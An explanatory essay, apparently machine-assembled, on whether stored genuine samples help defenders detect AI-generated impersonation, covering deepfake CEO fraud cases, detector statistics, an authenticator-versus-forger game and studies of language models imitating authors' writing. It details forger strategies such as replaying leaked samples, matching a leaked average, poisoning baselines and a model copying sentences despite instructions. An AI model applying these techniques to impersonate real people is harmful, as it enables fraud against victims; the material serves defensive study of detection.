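# Does private baseline data give defenders a lasting edge against AI impersonation?

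## Personal baselines and how they are used to detect fakes

A personal baseline is a stored set of genuine samples from one person, such as old emails, recorded calls or past payments, or a profile that software has calculated from such samples. Banks, employers and forensic researchers compare new activity with the baseline to judge whether it comes from that person. The same method works for an account or a whole organisation. Bank clerks did much the same thing before computers when they checked a signature against the card on file. Baselines matter more now because generative AI lets a stranger imitate someone's writing, voice or appearance on video. Security specialists and AI developers disagree about how much stored samples help against a forger with such tools, and whether the help will last.

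Suppose a finance clerk gets an email from the company's director asking for an urgent, confidential transfer, and half an hour later the director's voice confirms it by phone. The company has kept three years of the director's email and a few hours of recorded calls. Software compares the new email with the old ones, checking the greeting, sentence length, time of sending and the kind of request this director makes of this clerk. It also compares the call with the recordings. If the match is poor enough, the payment is held while someone calls the director back on a known number.

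New York prosecutors allege that three people used a very similar scheme to target thousands of companies and steal about $129 million, according to the indictment described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Accounting staff received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, then a phone or video call that used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. A supposed lawyer then told the employee where to wire the money. These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three were still pending in November 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, quotes the opening of one of the emails: "We need to loop you into a deal we’ve been working on". Nothing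 in that sentence looks machine-made or even odd. Whether a baseline would have helped depends partly on whether the chief executive normally wrote to that employee.

### How the comparison works

Enrolment is the collection of the genuine samples that make up a baseline. A personal detector checks whether new material fits one person's baseline. For text, researchers call this authorship verification, which means deciding whether the person who wrote a set of known texts also wrote a disputed one. A generic detector checks for general signs of machine generation or fraud without using a personal baseline, so it can protect people who have never been enrolled.

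Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, describe a personal detector for fake video whose steps are easy to follow. The software converts each three-second stretch of genuine footage into a list of numbers describing the face and its movements. It does the same with the suspect video and takes the closest match as a similarity score, S. That score means little alone, because some people vary more than others from one recording to the next. So the software also scores each genuine video against the rest of the set, which gives the person's normal average μ and normal spread σ, and then reports

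z = (S − μ) / σ.

Suppose the director's genuine videos score 0.80 on average, with a spread of 0.05. A new video that scores 0.65 is three spreads below that average, which is suspicious. If a colleague's videos have the same average but a spread of 0.15, the same score is only one spread below and doesn't show that the video is fake. Personal detectors for typing or spending measure different things, but most also need some way to account for how much a person normally varies.

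Methods vary widely in how much enrolment they need. One older video method needs an hour of footage per person, according to *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026), while *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses a single genuine example. The samples also have to cover the right people and channels. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the head of its parent company, followed by a call in the cloned voice of a partner at a law firm. The bank sent €95 million abroad, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). A baseline made from company email would not have covered a WhatsApp message, and a bank may have no recordings of an outside lawyer. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers, but only after the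 money had left, and the authorities recovered about €53 million.

Baselines also become outdated because a person's genuine behaviour changes over time, which is called drift. The director might move to a new role, buy a phone with a different keyboard, or start dictating messages. An old baseline then makes the real director look like an impostor. The company can keep adding recent messages to the baseline, but if a forgery goes undetected, the software will start learning from the forger's messages too.

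### Who else has the samples

A defender's baseline data can be private, public, or stolen. A director's internal mail is a private baseline if it exists only on the company's servers, where an attacker cannot see it. A president's speeches are public, so a forger can learn from them as well as a detector can. Stolen records were once private, and to the defender they still look private. A company may not learn for months that its customer profiles are for sale.

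Leaked samples are genuine samples that an attacker has stolen or taken from public sources. The attacker can use them to train or prompt a generator, or can replay them, which means presenting them again in whole or in part. A replayed voicemail contains the director's real voice, so a detector that only checks whether the voice sounds like the director's should accept it.

A baseline can be partly private and partly leaked. Every email has at least one recipient, who keeps a copy. A thief who gets into one supplier's mailbox will find the director's mail to that supplier, but not to anyone else. It seems better to ask how much of a baseline has leaked, and which part, than whether it is secret.

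Much of the research on video uses public material. Affatato and colleagues, for example, start from the premise that public figures appear in abundant genuine footage. A detector that works in this setting must be picking up something the forger could have copied but got wrong, so secrecy cannot explain its success. To show that privacy helps, an experiment has to give the same forger more or fewer of the target's samples and measure the difference in detection.

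### False alarms and rare fakes

A detector flags an item as suspicious when its score falls below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine items. The share of genuine items flagged is the false positive rate. Because this trade-off depends on the threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing one. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random genuine item as more genuine than a random fake. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

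A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Boo and colleagues report an AUC of 99.4% on one collection of Korean videos, but two detectors with that AUC could perform very differently. One might rank everything correctly except for 0.6% of the fakes, which it rates as more convincing than any genuine item. It could catch the other 99.4% of fakes without a single false alarm. The other might rank everything correctly except for 0.6% of the genuine items, which it rates as less convincing than any fake. It couldn't catch any fakes without flagging all of those genuine items first. If fakes are rare, its false alarms will far outnumber the fakes it catches.

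And fakes usually are rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 is a forgery, and a detector catches 99% of forgeries while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of genuine messages. Out of 10 million messages, 100 are fake and the detector catches 99. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 genuine ones. That makes about 100 false alarms for each fake caught, and an employee who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding a real forgery. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are fake, *d* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

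P(fake, given an alarm) = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

Since *b* is tiny, almost everything depends on *f*. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The effect of changing each number is easy to see:

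| Fakes per 100,000 messages | Fakes caught | False positive rate | False alarms per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01% | about 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.001% | about 2 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 |

Catching every fake barely changes the burden. A cautious detector that misses half of them might be far more usable. Another option, shown in the bottom row, is to check only the kinds of messages where fraud is most common, such as requests to pay a new account.

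A company can also combine baselines. The clerk's case involved two checks, one on the email and one on the voice. If each has the error rates above, their mistakes are independent, and the payment stops only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall to about one for every ten fakes caught. But the mistakes may well not be independent, since a director who is ill and travelling will write strangely and sound strange on the same day. A forger also now has to fool only one of the two checks.

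### What would count as an edge

"Edge" here means how much better a detector performs with a personal baseline than the best detector without one, against the strongest attacker tested. A very good personal detector can therefore have no edge, for example if it catches 95% of fakes and a generic detector catches just as many at the same false positive rate.

Affatato and colleagues found that a personal detector's edge can depend heavily on video compression. They compared their personal detector with four generic ones on four sets of videos. On the original files, the best generic detector had a mean AUC of 95.2% and the personal detector 90.8%, so the personal detector's edge was −4.4 points. When the researchers compressed the videos heavily, as video-sharing platforms do, the best generic detector fell to 70.4% and the personal one to 86.2%, an edge of +15.8 points. This is probably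 because generic detectors rely on fine traces left by the generator, which compression largely destroys, while the shape and movement of a face survive.

That is good evidence for an edge on compressed video, with some reservations. The four generic detectors date from 2020 to 2022, and a newer one might have done better. The fakes came from existing collections, so none were made to evade this detector. A convincing test would include a forger who knows how the detector works and tunes the fakes to pass it. The edge would be gone if the detector lost its lead over generic detectors against that forger, or if an up-to-date generic detector matched it.

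An edge is "lasting" if it survives as generators improve while the attacker's access to samples stays the same. Access is held fixed because a detector that fails after its baseline is stolen shows the value of secrecy but reveals little about the effect of better AI. A fair test would keep the leaked samples the same, replace the generator with a better one every year or so, and each time compare the personal detector with the best generic detector available. A steady gap between the two would be evidence of a lasting edge, but a gap that shrank with each new generator would be evidence against it, even if the gap were still large when the test ended.

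Shiohara and colleagues provide something like one step of this test. Their detector learns only from real videos, first of many people and then of the person it protects. It detected videos from Sora 2, a recent OpenAI video generator, while earlier methods did poorly on them. This is encouraging, but an edge would have to survive several such steps to count as lasting.

The gap can also close if generic detectors improve. They tend to struggle with unfamiliar generators, a weakness that *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) and *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) both describe. The second paper proposes a generic detector meant to overcome this weakness and tests it on 14 sets of fake videos released between 2019 and 2025. If such work succeeds, personal baselines could lose their edge even with no improvement in forgeries. The edge could also grow while both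 kinds of detector get worse, which would leave the clerk less protected.

### Optimists and pessimists

The optimistic argument is that defenders know their own environment and forgers have to guess at it, which security people call the home-field advantage. Scheidel (2025), in *Tactical Auditing and Monitoring*, a talk for the security training organisation SANS, argues that defenders have this advantage if they have turned on the right monitoring, because attackers who break into a network must still move around inside it to get what they want. Afferton (2025), in *AI Gives Cyber Defenders a Home-Field Advantage*, thinks AI tools can increase the advantage, though Afferton's employer, the contractor Peraton, sells such tools. Both are writing about intruders in computer systems. Applying the argument to forged voices takes a further step, which seems reasonable for some kinds of behaviour.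 For example, a forger who has heard a director give speeches still does not know how the director talks to a particular clerk about overdue invoices.

Shiohara and colleagues give a more technical reason for optimism. A detector trained on known fakes becomes biased towards them. Training it on how a particular person talks instead avoids this bias, and the person stays the same when a new generator appears.

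Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known pessimist. He told bankers at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was "crazy" for institutions still to accept a voiceprint (a stored voice baseline) as proof of identity, because "AI has fully defeated that". According to Fortune (2025), his reason was that AI models can reproduce anyone's voice from a few short audio samples. This is few-shot learning, which means imitating or recognising a new person from a handful of examples by using what a model has learned from many other people. It weakens the home-field argument because a forger who needs only seconds of speech does not need to steal the archive. Leaks make the problem worse over time, because after a breach the director can change a password but not a voice.

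Altman was talking about voices and Scheidel about activity inside a network, so both could be right. The defender's advantage seems to depend largely on how well a forger can predict a person's unobserved traits and habits from data about other people. A formal game between an authenticator and a forger can make this question precise. A model trained on recordings of millions of speakers can make a good guess at how the director would pronounce a word missing from the director's recordings, but it has no comparable way to guess which supplier the director always pays late.

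## How much private samples are worth: a game between an authenticator and a forger

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between an authenticator, who has to decide whether a batch of samples comes from a particular person, and a forger, who has obtained some of that person's samples and tries to get a fake batch accepted. Earlier theorists usually limited what a forger could do. Mor and colleagues let the forger generate anything and limited only what the forger knows, because they thought generators were improving too quickly for any other limit to be worth assuming.

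This makes the game useful for judging whether an edge can last, because a better generator can't help a forger who already makes the best possible use of the leaked samples. If the authenticator still has an edge against such a forger, better AI alone can't remove it, at least in situations that resemble the game.

The authenticator holds a baseline of *k* genuine samples of the person, and the forger holds *m* leaked ones. Anyone claiming to be the person must present a batch of *n* samples. At an office door with a face scanner, *k* might be the number of photos in an employee's file, *m* the number a thief has found online and *n* the number the scanner takes each morning. The authenticator can't see the leaked samples, and the forger can't see the baseline. Half of the batches are genuine, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

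The authenticator chooses a decision rule first, and the forger then picks the best attack on it. Mor and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. At equilibrium, the authenticator is as accurate as if the forger had moved first. So the authenticator could publish its rule without losing accuracy, as long as the baseline stayed private.

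### Replay

If the forger has at least as many samples as the test requires (*m* ≥ *n*), the authenticator's best possible accuracy is 50%, however large *k* is. The forger can present *n* of the leaked samples, which have the same statistical properties as *n* fresh ones because they came from the same person. An authenticator with a million private photos of an employee would know exactly what the employee looks like, but still couldn't tell whether a new set of photos was fresh or stolen.

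The authenticator could respond by raising *n*, but this is often impractical. An employee might put up with five photos at the door but not five hundred. The finance clerk has a harder problem, because the whole fraud may consist of one email. Counting each sentence as a separate sample doesn't help, because splitting the suspect email into ten samples also splits each stolen email into ten leaked ones.

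Replay is harder in practice than in the game. A company may have its own copies of what leaked, so if a thief steals the director's old emails from a supplier and resends one, the company can find the original in its archive. Replaying can also leave traces. Some security systems recognise a radio transmitter by tiny hardware flaws that distort its signal. Early studies of replay attacks on such systems found that the replaying device adds flaws of its own, according to *Replicating the Signature* (2026).

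More importantly, an old sample may not contain what the forger needs. The director's email from last year won't include a request for the clerk to pay the forger's new account. A caller who has only recordings can't read out a number that the clerk has just made up.

### Forging an average

When the forger has fewer samples than the test requires (*m* < *n*), some of the batch has to be new. Mor and colleagues solved this case exactly for data that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Each sample is a list of *d* measurements, such as the pitch and timing of a voice, which vary from sample to sample around the person's own average. Both players know how much the measurements vary, but neither knows the true average. To keep the algebra short, assume that the measurements are independent and that each has a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the spread σ.)

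The average of *n* genuine samples differs from the person's true average by an error with variance 1/*n*. The baseline's average also has an error, with variance 1/*k*. The gap between the two averages therefore has variance 1/*n* + 1/*k* in each measurement.

The forger estimates the true average from the leaked samples, with an error variance of 1/*m*. The best forger then generates *n* new samples and shifts them all by the same amount, so that their average exactly equals the leaked average. The samples still vary among themselves as genuine ones would, and the gap between their average and the baseline average has a variance of only 1/*m* + 1/*k*. Without the shift, random variation in their average would add another 1/*n*.

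That is still too large, because *m* is smaller than *n*. The ratio of the fake variance to the genuine one is

r = (1/*m* + 1/*k*) / (1/*n* + 1/*k*) = (1 + ρ) / (δ + ρ),

where δ = *m*/*n* and ρ = *m*/*k*. The authenticator doesn't need to look for signs of machine generation, and in this model there are none. It checks only whether the batch's average is further from the baseline than it should be.

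To use all *d* measurements, the authenticator squares the gap in each one, adds up the squares and divides by the genuine variance, 1/*n* + 1/*k*. For genuine batches the total follows a standard distribution called chi-square with *d* degrees of freedom, which averages *d*. For fakes it averages *r* times as much. A total of *d·r*·ln *r*/(*r* − 1) is equally likely from either, so the authenticator accepts anything below that cutoff. If F(x) is the chance that a chi-square value falls below x, then

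accuracy = ½ + ½ [F(*d·r*·ln *r*/(*r* − 1)) − F(*d*·ln *r*/(*r* − 1))].

The first F is the share of genuine batches that the authenticator accepts, and the second is the share of fakes.

Take a voice test with 100 measurements, a baseline of 10 samples, a test of 20 and a leak of 10. The genuine variance is 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15 and the fake variance is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so *r* is 1.33. The total averages 100 for genuine batches and 133 for fakes, and the cutoff is about 115. The authenticator accepts about 86% of genuine batches and 17% of fakes, which gives an accuracy of 84.5%. The same formula gives these results for other leaks and baselines:

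| Leaked samples | Accuracy with a baseline of 10 | Baseline of 100 | Unlimited baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 15 | 64.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A bigger baseline *k* helps, but it can't raise *r* above *n*/*m*, because even an authenticator who knows the true average has to allow for normal variation in a batch of *n*. With 19 leaked samples, an unlimited baseline gives an accuracy of only 57%. Preventing leaks can help much more. Starting from a baseline of 10 and a leak of 10, halving the leak helps exactly as much as making the baseline infinite. A longer test also helps, but increasing *n* can't raise *r* above 1 + *k*/*m*.

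The authenticator can do fairly well even with less data than the forger. With 5 baseline samples against 10 leaked samples, its accuracy is 74%. Accuracy rises quickly with the number of measurements. If the baseline and the leak each contain 10 samples, accuracy is 62% with 10 measurements, 84.5% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. This is encouraging for faces and voices, which have many measurable features. But only measurements that add new information count, and a photo with a million pixels has far fewer than a million of those.

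Without a baseline, the authenticator would have nothing to compare the batch's average with, and the best forger would hold accuracy to 50%. Any accuracy above 50% in this model is therefore the baseline's edge, and that edge lasts. In the voice example, the authenticator is 96% accurate against a forger who generates samples in the obvious way, without correcting their average. As the forger's technique improves, accuracy falls to 84.5% and stops there. If 20 samples leaked, accuracy against the unskilled forger would still be 84.5%, although the forger could bring it down to 50% by simply replaying them.

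If only one batch in 100,000 were fake, then with 5 leaked samples and a baseline of 10, the authenticator would still raise more than 600 false alarms for each fake caught. But it can move the cutoff until it rejects only one genuine batch in 100,000. It would then still catch about 84% of fakes, with slightly more than one false alarm for each one caught. The forger can't exploit the change, because matching the leaked average is its best strategy at any cutoff.

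### How far leaked samples stretch

*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies a very similar problem from the forger's side. It examines how many convincing samples a forger can make from a smaller number of genuine ones if the verifier knows the source perfectly, which is like having an unlimited baseline. For bell-curve data with an unknown average and *d* measurements per sample, a forger can stretch *m* genuine samples to about *m* + *m*/√*d*, give or take a constant factor. That is about a tenth more samples with 100 measurements and about a hundredth more with 10,000. This fits the ceiling in the authentication game, where a forger facing an unlimited baseline does well only if *m* is nearly as large as *n*.

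Axelrod and colleagues proved that if *m* is small compared with *d* (below roughly *d*/log *d*), a forger can't succeed by presenting all the leaked samples and mixing in a few new ones. The forger bases the new samples on the average of the leaked ones, and presenting both lets the verifier detect the connection. The best forger has to alter the genuine samples slightly to hide it.

The same paper also considers a verifier who can see the leaked samples. The forger can then no longer succeed by just stretching them and has to learn what the source is like, which takes on the order of *d* samples instead of √*d*. That is a good reason for a company to keep copies of anything that might leak. With email, it will usually have copies of some leaked messages but not others, an intermediate case that Axelrod and colleagues left as an open question.

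*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, a later paper by Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022), finds similar limits for many kinds of data besides bell curves with a known spread. It also shows that a forger who doesn't know how much the measurements vary, or which ones vary together, can add only about *m*/*d* samples. With 100 measurements, that is one extra sample for every hundred leaked, compared with about ten for a forger who has this knowledge. A defender might therefore gain from measuring things whose normal variation is hard to learn.

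### The game with real faces

There is no simple formula for faces, so Mor and colleagues trained two neural networks to play the game against each other. The forger generated new photos from one leaked photo, and the authenticator compared a test batch of five photos with a baseline of five. (On bell-curve data, networks trained this way came very close to the accuracy the formula predicts.) The photos were frames from VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of people talking, with 5,994 people for training and 118 others for testing.

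The researchers gave the same task to ArcFace, then a leading system for checking whether two photos show the same person. They also ran a version with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, in which the forger imitated a character instead of a person. The table gives each detector's accuracy against three attacks:

| Detector | Real samples of another person or character | Replay | Learned forger |
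|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: ArcFace | 99.8% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| Faces: trained for the game | 89.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Characters: standard network | 99.4% | 50.9% | 78.5% |
| Characters: trained for the game | 91.2% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

ArcFace was almost useless against the learned forger, even though it could tell people apart almost perfectly and had the same five baseline photos as the network trained for the game. So a private baseline is not enough without a test built to catch forgers.

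The replay results suggest why. With only one leaked photo, replay meant presenting it five times. ArcFace checks only how well a face matches, and a real photo of the right person matches well even when it is repeated. The network trained for the game also measured how much the photos in a batch differed from one another.

These scores are out of date, because the photos were only 64 pixels wide and today's generators are far better. The network trained for the game also did much worse than ArcFace against ordinary impostors, and few offices would accept a door scanner that was wrong 10% of the time. The experiment does show how misleading an easy test can be, since a company that tried ArcFace only on photos of other people would have thought it nearly infallible. But it doesn't measure the edge a baseline gives, because every detector had one, or the value of secrecy, because the forger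 always had exactly one sample.

### When the forgery has a job to do

A fraudster usually needs a sample that serves the fraud as well as being convincing. An email that imitates the director perfectly is no use to a thief if it doesn't ask for money. An older series of games comes closer to this situation. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, consider an attacker who starts with material from a different source and may alter it only by a limited amount. For example, someone might try to make a photo seem to come from another camera without ruining the picture. The defender compares how often each symbol or value appears in the suspect material and in the baseline.

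If a source differs enough from the genuine one, the defender's chance of missing a forgery shrinks exponentially as the samples get longer, whatever permitted alterations the attacker makes. This holds even if the attacker has a copy of the baseline. Barni and Tondi call the remaining sources the indistinguishability region, where the defender has no such guarantee. Secrecy doesn't shrink this region, which is the same whether the attacker has the defender's own samples or a separate set from the same source. At best, private samples make the error rate fall faster outside it.

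This result is compatible with private samples being valuable in the authentication game, because the two games have different requirements. Barni and Tondi let everyone's samples grow together, including the attacker's, and require the false positive rate to fall exponentially. To meet that requirement, the defender has to accept anything within a fixed distance of the baseline. An attacker with enough samples can estimate the source so accurately that the remaining error is tiny compared with that distance. In Mor and colleagues' game, the authenticator relies entirely on that small error to detect the forger. Their authenticator would also lose its advantage if it had to meet the same false positive requirement while *m*, *n* and *k* all grew in proportion.

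The limit on alterations also applies in practice. *Replicating the Signature* points out that a fake radio signal must imitate the target device and remain readable. Stronger alterations can improve the imitation but garble the message. The forger of the director's email has a similar problem, because a polite, unhurried message might pass more easily but is less likely to get the money sent today.

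An attacker may also be able to corrupt the baseline by slipping forgeries into its updates. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) worked out how much damage this can do. If 10 of the director's 100 stored emails are fake, and the company knows how many are fake but not which ones, it has to allow for every possible set of ten to be sure of not rejecting the real director. In the worst case, it sets aside ten genuine emails and keeps all the fakes, which are then 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%.

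If a share α of the baseline is fake, the attacker can shift its apparent frequencies by up to α/(1 − α). For example, if 10% of the baseline is fake and the director really opens 20% of emails with "Dear", a forger who does so 31% of the time can't be told apart from the director on that measure. Once half of the baseline is fake, the attacker can pass off material from any source without altering it. Replacing genuine samples works even better than adding fakes, because the attacker needs to corrupt a smaller share.

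### Samples from real people

In all of these games, samples are independent draws from a source that never changes. Samples from real people are rarely independent. Five frames from one video share the same clothes, lighting and background, and a week of emails may all concern one deal. A thousand recordings from a single afternoon might be only as useful as a handful of independent ones. The same is true of the forger's samples, so it matters a lot which side has seen the person in more varied situations. Three years of email will include illness, holidays and bad news, which a leaked podcast interview probably won't. Mor and colleagues left dependent samples for future work, but thought them particularly important for fake video and audio.

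Suppose the director's true average has drifted since enrolment by a random amount with variance *v*, and the leaked samples are recent. The genuine and fake variances in the formula then both increase by *v*, as they would with a smaller baseline. In the voice example with 10 leaked samples, a *v* of 0.1 reduces accuracy from 84.5% to 74%. With that much drift, even an unlimited old baseline is worth no more than ten up-to-date samples.

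The problem is worse if the leaked samples are as old as the baseline. The forger then imitates how the director used to behave, which is what the baseline describes. In the same example, the fake variance is 0.2, while the genuine variance has grown to 0.25. The fakes fit the baseline better than the real director does, and more data from the same period won't fix that.

The formula also depends on both players knowing what kind of variation to expect. If the director's measurements stray far from their average more often than a bell curve predicts, the authenticator will reject more genuine batches than it should. Mor and colleagues also assume, in their bell-curve case, that the forger learns about the person's average only from the leaked samples. But few-shot learning lets a forger guess part of that average, which works like having extra leaked samples. If the director has a fairly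 typical voice, the effective *m* may be well above the number of recordings a thief has stolen.

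## Writing style: authorship tests against language models

The forger in the authentication game makes the best possible use of the leaked samples, but real forgers often don't. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He presumably had plenty of her real emails, but he copied only the habit he had noticed, which was her frequent use of semicolons. Forensic linguists later found that he and Debbie used semicolons for different grammatical purposes, as Zeng and Nini (2026) recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

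A language model can read far more samples than a human forger, and it might pick up habits that a person would miss. Researchers have tested this by giving models samples of someone's writing, asking for imitations and running authorship verification on the results. Their findings conflict, in large part because the verifiers differ.

### How the tests work

One long-established method, n-gram tracing, looks for short sequences of characters that two texts share. In Zeng and Nini's version, software first hides the topic by replacing most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a label for the type of word. "I have sent the new invoice to the bank" becomes something like "I have VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN to the NOUN". That leaves mostly grammar and punctuation. The software then lists every different sequence of nine characters in the disputed text and in the known ones, and calculates

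similarity = sequences in both lists / sequences in the shorter list.

If the disputed email contains 400 different sequences and 120 of them also occur in the director's old mail, the score is 0.3. The method works because people repeat their phrasing.

A newer method, LambdaG, also hides the topic. It estimates how likely the director is to use each word or label after the ones before it, and how likely other people are to do the same. It then adds up the logarithms of the ratios of the first estimate to the second. A construction that the director uses often and other people use rarely adds a lot to the total.

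LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a neural network that converts any text into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts by the same person and different for texts by different people. Its developers trained it on millions of Reddit posts without specifying which writing habits to look for, and it is hard to find out which ones it uses. To enrol the director, a company only needs to run some old emails through it. The company can then check a new message by measuring the cosine distance between its embedding and that of the old emails. This distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

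A score from any of these methods means little until someone knows how often genuine texts and other people's texts get a similar one. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(score, if the director wrote the text) / P(score, if someone else did).

If 20% of the director's genuine emails score about 0.3 and 2% of other people's emails do, the ratio is 10, which favours the director as the author. Zeng and Nini report the logarithm of this ratio. A positive value supports the claimed author, a negative value supports a different author, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

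The likelihood ratio isn't the probability that the director wrote the email because, like the false positive rate, it doesn't account for how rare forgeries are. It also depends on who "someone else" is. Analysts usually estimate the ratio's denominator from ordinary people writing as themselves. A forger imitating the director might score 0.3 much more than 2% of the time, and then a ratio of 10 would greatly overstate the evidence. The face-matching system ArcFace had the same weakness in the authentication game.

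### What prompted imitations get wrong

Zeng and Nini asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite one person's text in the style of another, using genuine samples of the target's writing. They tested emails from the energy company Enron, text and chat messages, and tweets. The simplest of their four prompts was a one-sentence instruction. In the other three, GPT-4o had to write its own instructions, follow a checklist of features in the role of an expert mimic, or produce several plans and drafts and choose the best.

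Six verifiers mostly rejected the generated texts, and none of the elaborate prompts consistently worked better than the simple one. The weakest verifier, a neural network called AdHominem, often gave scores close to zero, which are inconclusive.

Some verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These are relative increases, and a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the ordinary emails. Its increase is large partly because it did so badly on those emails, which should have been easier to reject.

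The improvement is probably because people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. Zeng and Nini measured how unpredictable the words in each text were, what share of them were distinct, and how far a compression program could shrink the text. By all three measures, the imitations were more varied than the target's real writing. For example, a director who opens with "just a quick one" this week will probably do it again next week, whereas GPT-4o tends to vary the wording.

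This makes it hard to say how much of the success came from the baseline data. Unusually varied wording is a sign of machine writing in general, and Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and another neural verifier, STAR, were partly acting as AI detectors. A generic AI detector might have caught the same imitations without any baseline, but the experiment didn't include such a detector.

Secrecy can't explain the verifiers' success either, because GPT-4o imitated samples from the same known texts that the verifiers used as a baseline. In the authentication game, a forger with that much access could win by replay. The targets were safe only because GPT-4o imitated them badly, so a better model could impersonate them even if no more of their writing leaked. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was already old when the study appeared in March 2026.

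*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen 3, an open model, when it imitated 50 bloggers. LUAR gave posts by the same blogger an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers 0.626. Qwen's imitations scored 0.484 against their targets without any information about them, and 0.508 with five sample posts, so they were less like the target's writing than another blogger's posts were. The samples did move Qwen's style towards each blogger, since LUAR could tell imitations of one blogger from imitations of another with an AUC of 91.8%, but the imitations remained much closer to Qwen's own style than to any blogger's.

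### Newer models, and one that copied

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a consistent style. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and then wrote a new review of a different kind of product. Half of the prompts gave minimal instructions, and the other half described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

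The researchers used LUAR to measure the distance between the new reviews and the samples. Among human reviewers in general, the average distance was 0.1967 between reviews by the same person and 0.3713 between reviews by different people. The best cutoff for separating the two was 0.2648, so an imitation below that distance passed as genuine. The last column of the table shows how many sentences exactly matched one in the samples.

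| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Passed as genuine | Copied sentences (simple, detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5% | 743, 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5% | 11, 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 2, 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 13, 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5% | 38, 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 34, 47 |

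Most of the models did no better than a random reviewer, and several did worse. Gemini 3 Pro came much closer, but largely by copying. Even when told not to, it copied 690 sentences into 200 reviews, including "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". When the researchers split each person's reviews in half and compared the halves, they found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

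Copying is a partial form of replay, so a test that measures only style gives no grounds for rejecting it. A search for repeated text would probably have caught most of Gemini's imitations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the closest match between a Gemini review and the samples averaged 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.33 between the two halves of a person's own reviews.

As with any replay, a company can find the original only if it has its own copy. The search is also less useful for very short messages, because genuine ones are often identical.

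The other models mostly repeated the reviewers' sentences less than the reviewers repeated their own. This fits Zeng and Nini's explanation, although the models in this experiment were newer.

Gupta and Ishihara also found that consistent writers were easier to imitate for five of the six models. The correlation between a reviewer's inconsistency and the distance of the imitations was about 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.36 and 0.52 for the other four. The correlation for DeepSeek, the sixth model, was weaker and not statistically significant. Reviewers whose style was far from that of other reviewers were neither easier nor harder to imitate.

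The result for consistent writers may partly reflect how average distance is calculated. If someone's reviews vary widely, any new text will tend to be further from them on average, even if the imitation is just as good. A verifier that allows for each person's normal variation could also be stricter with consistent writers. The chosen reviews were only 0.1313 apart on average, about half the cutoff the researchers applied to everyone, so a personal cutoff might have stopped many of the imitations that passed.

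False alarms are a bigger problem for a company. LUAR's AUC on pairs of human reviews was 96%, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the cutoff would reject 10–20% of genuine pairs. These reviews averaged about 700 words, far more than most emails. On blog posts averaging about 200 words, Sawant found that LUAR's AUC was only 76% for single posts, rising to 96% when it combined five. A style test could add useful evidence about a suspicious payment request, but a company that ran one on all its mail would face a huge number of false alarms.

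### Why other verifiers accepted imitations

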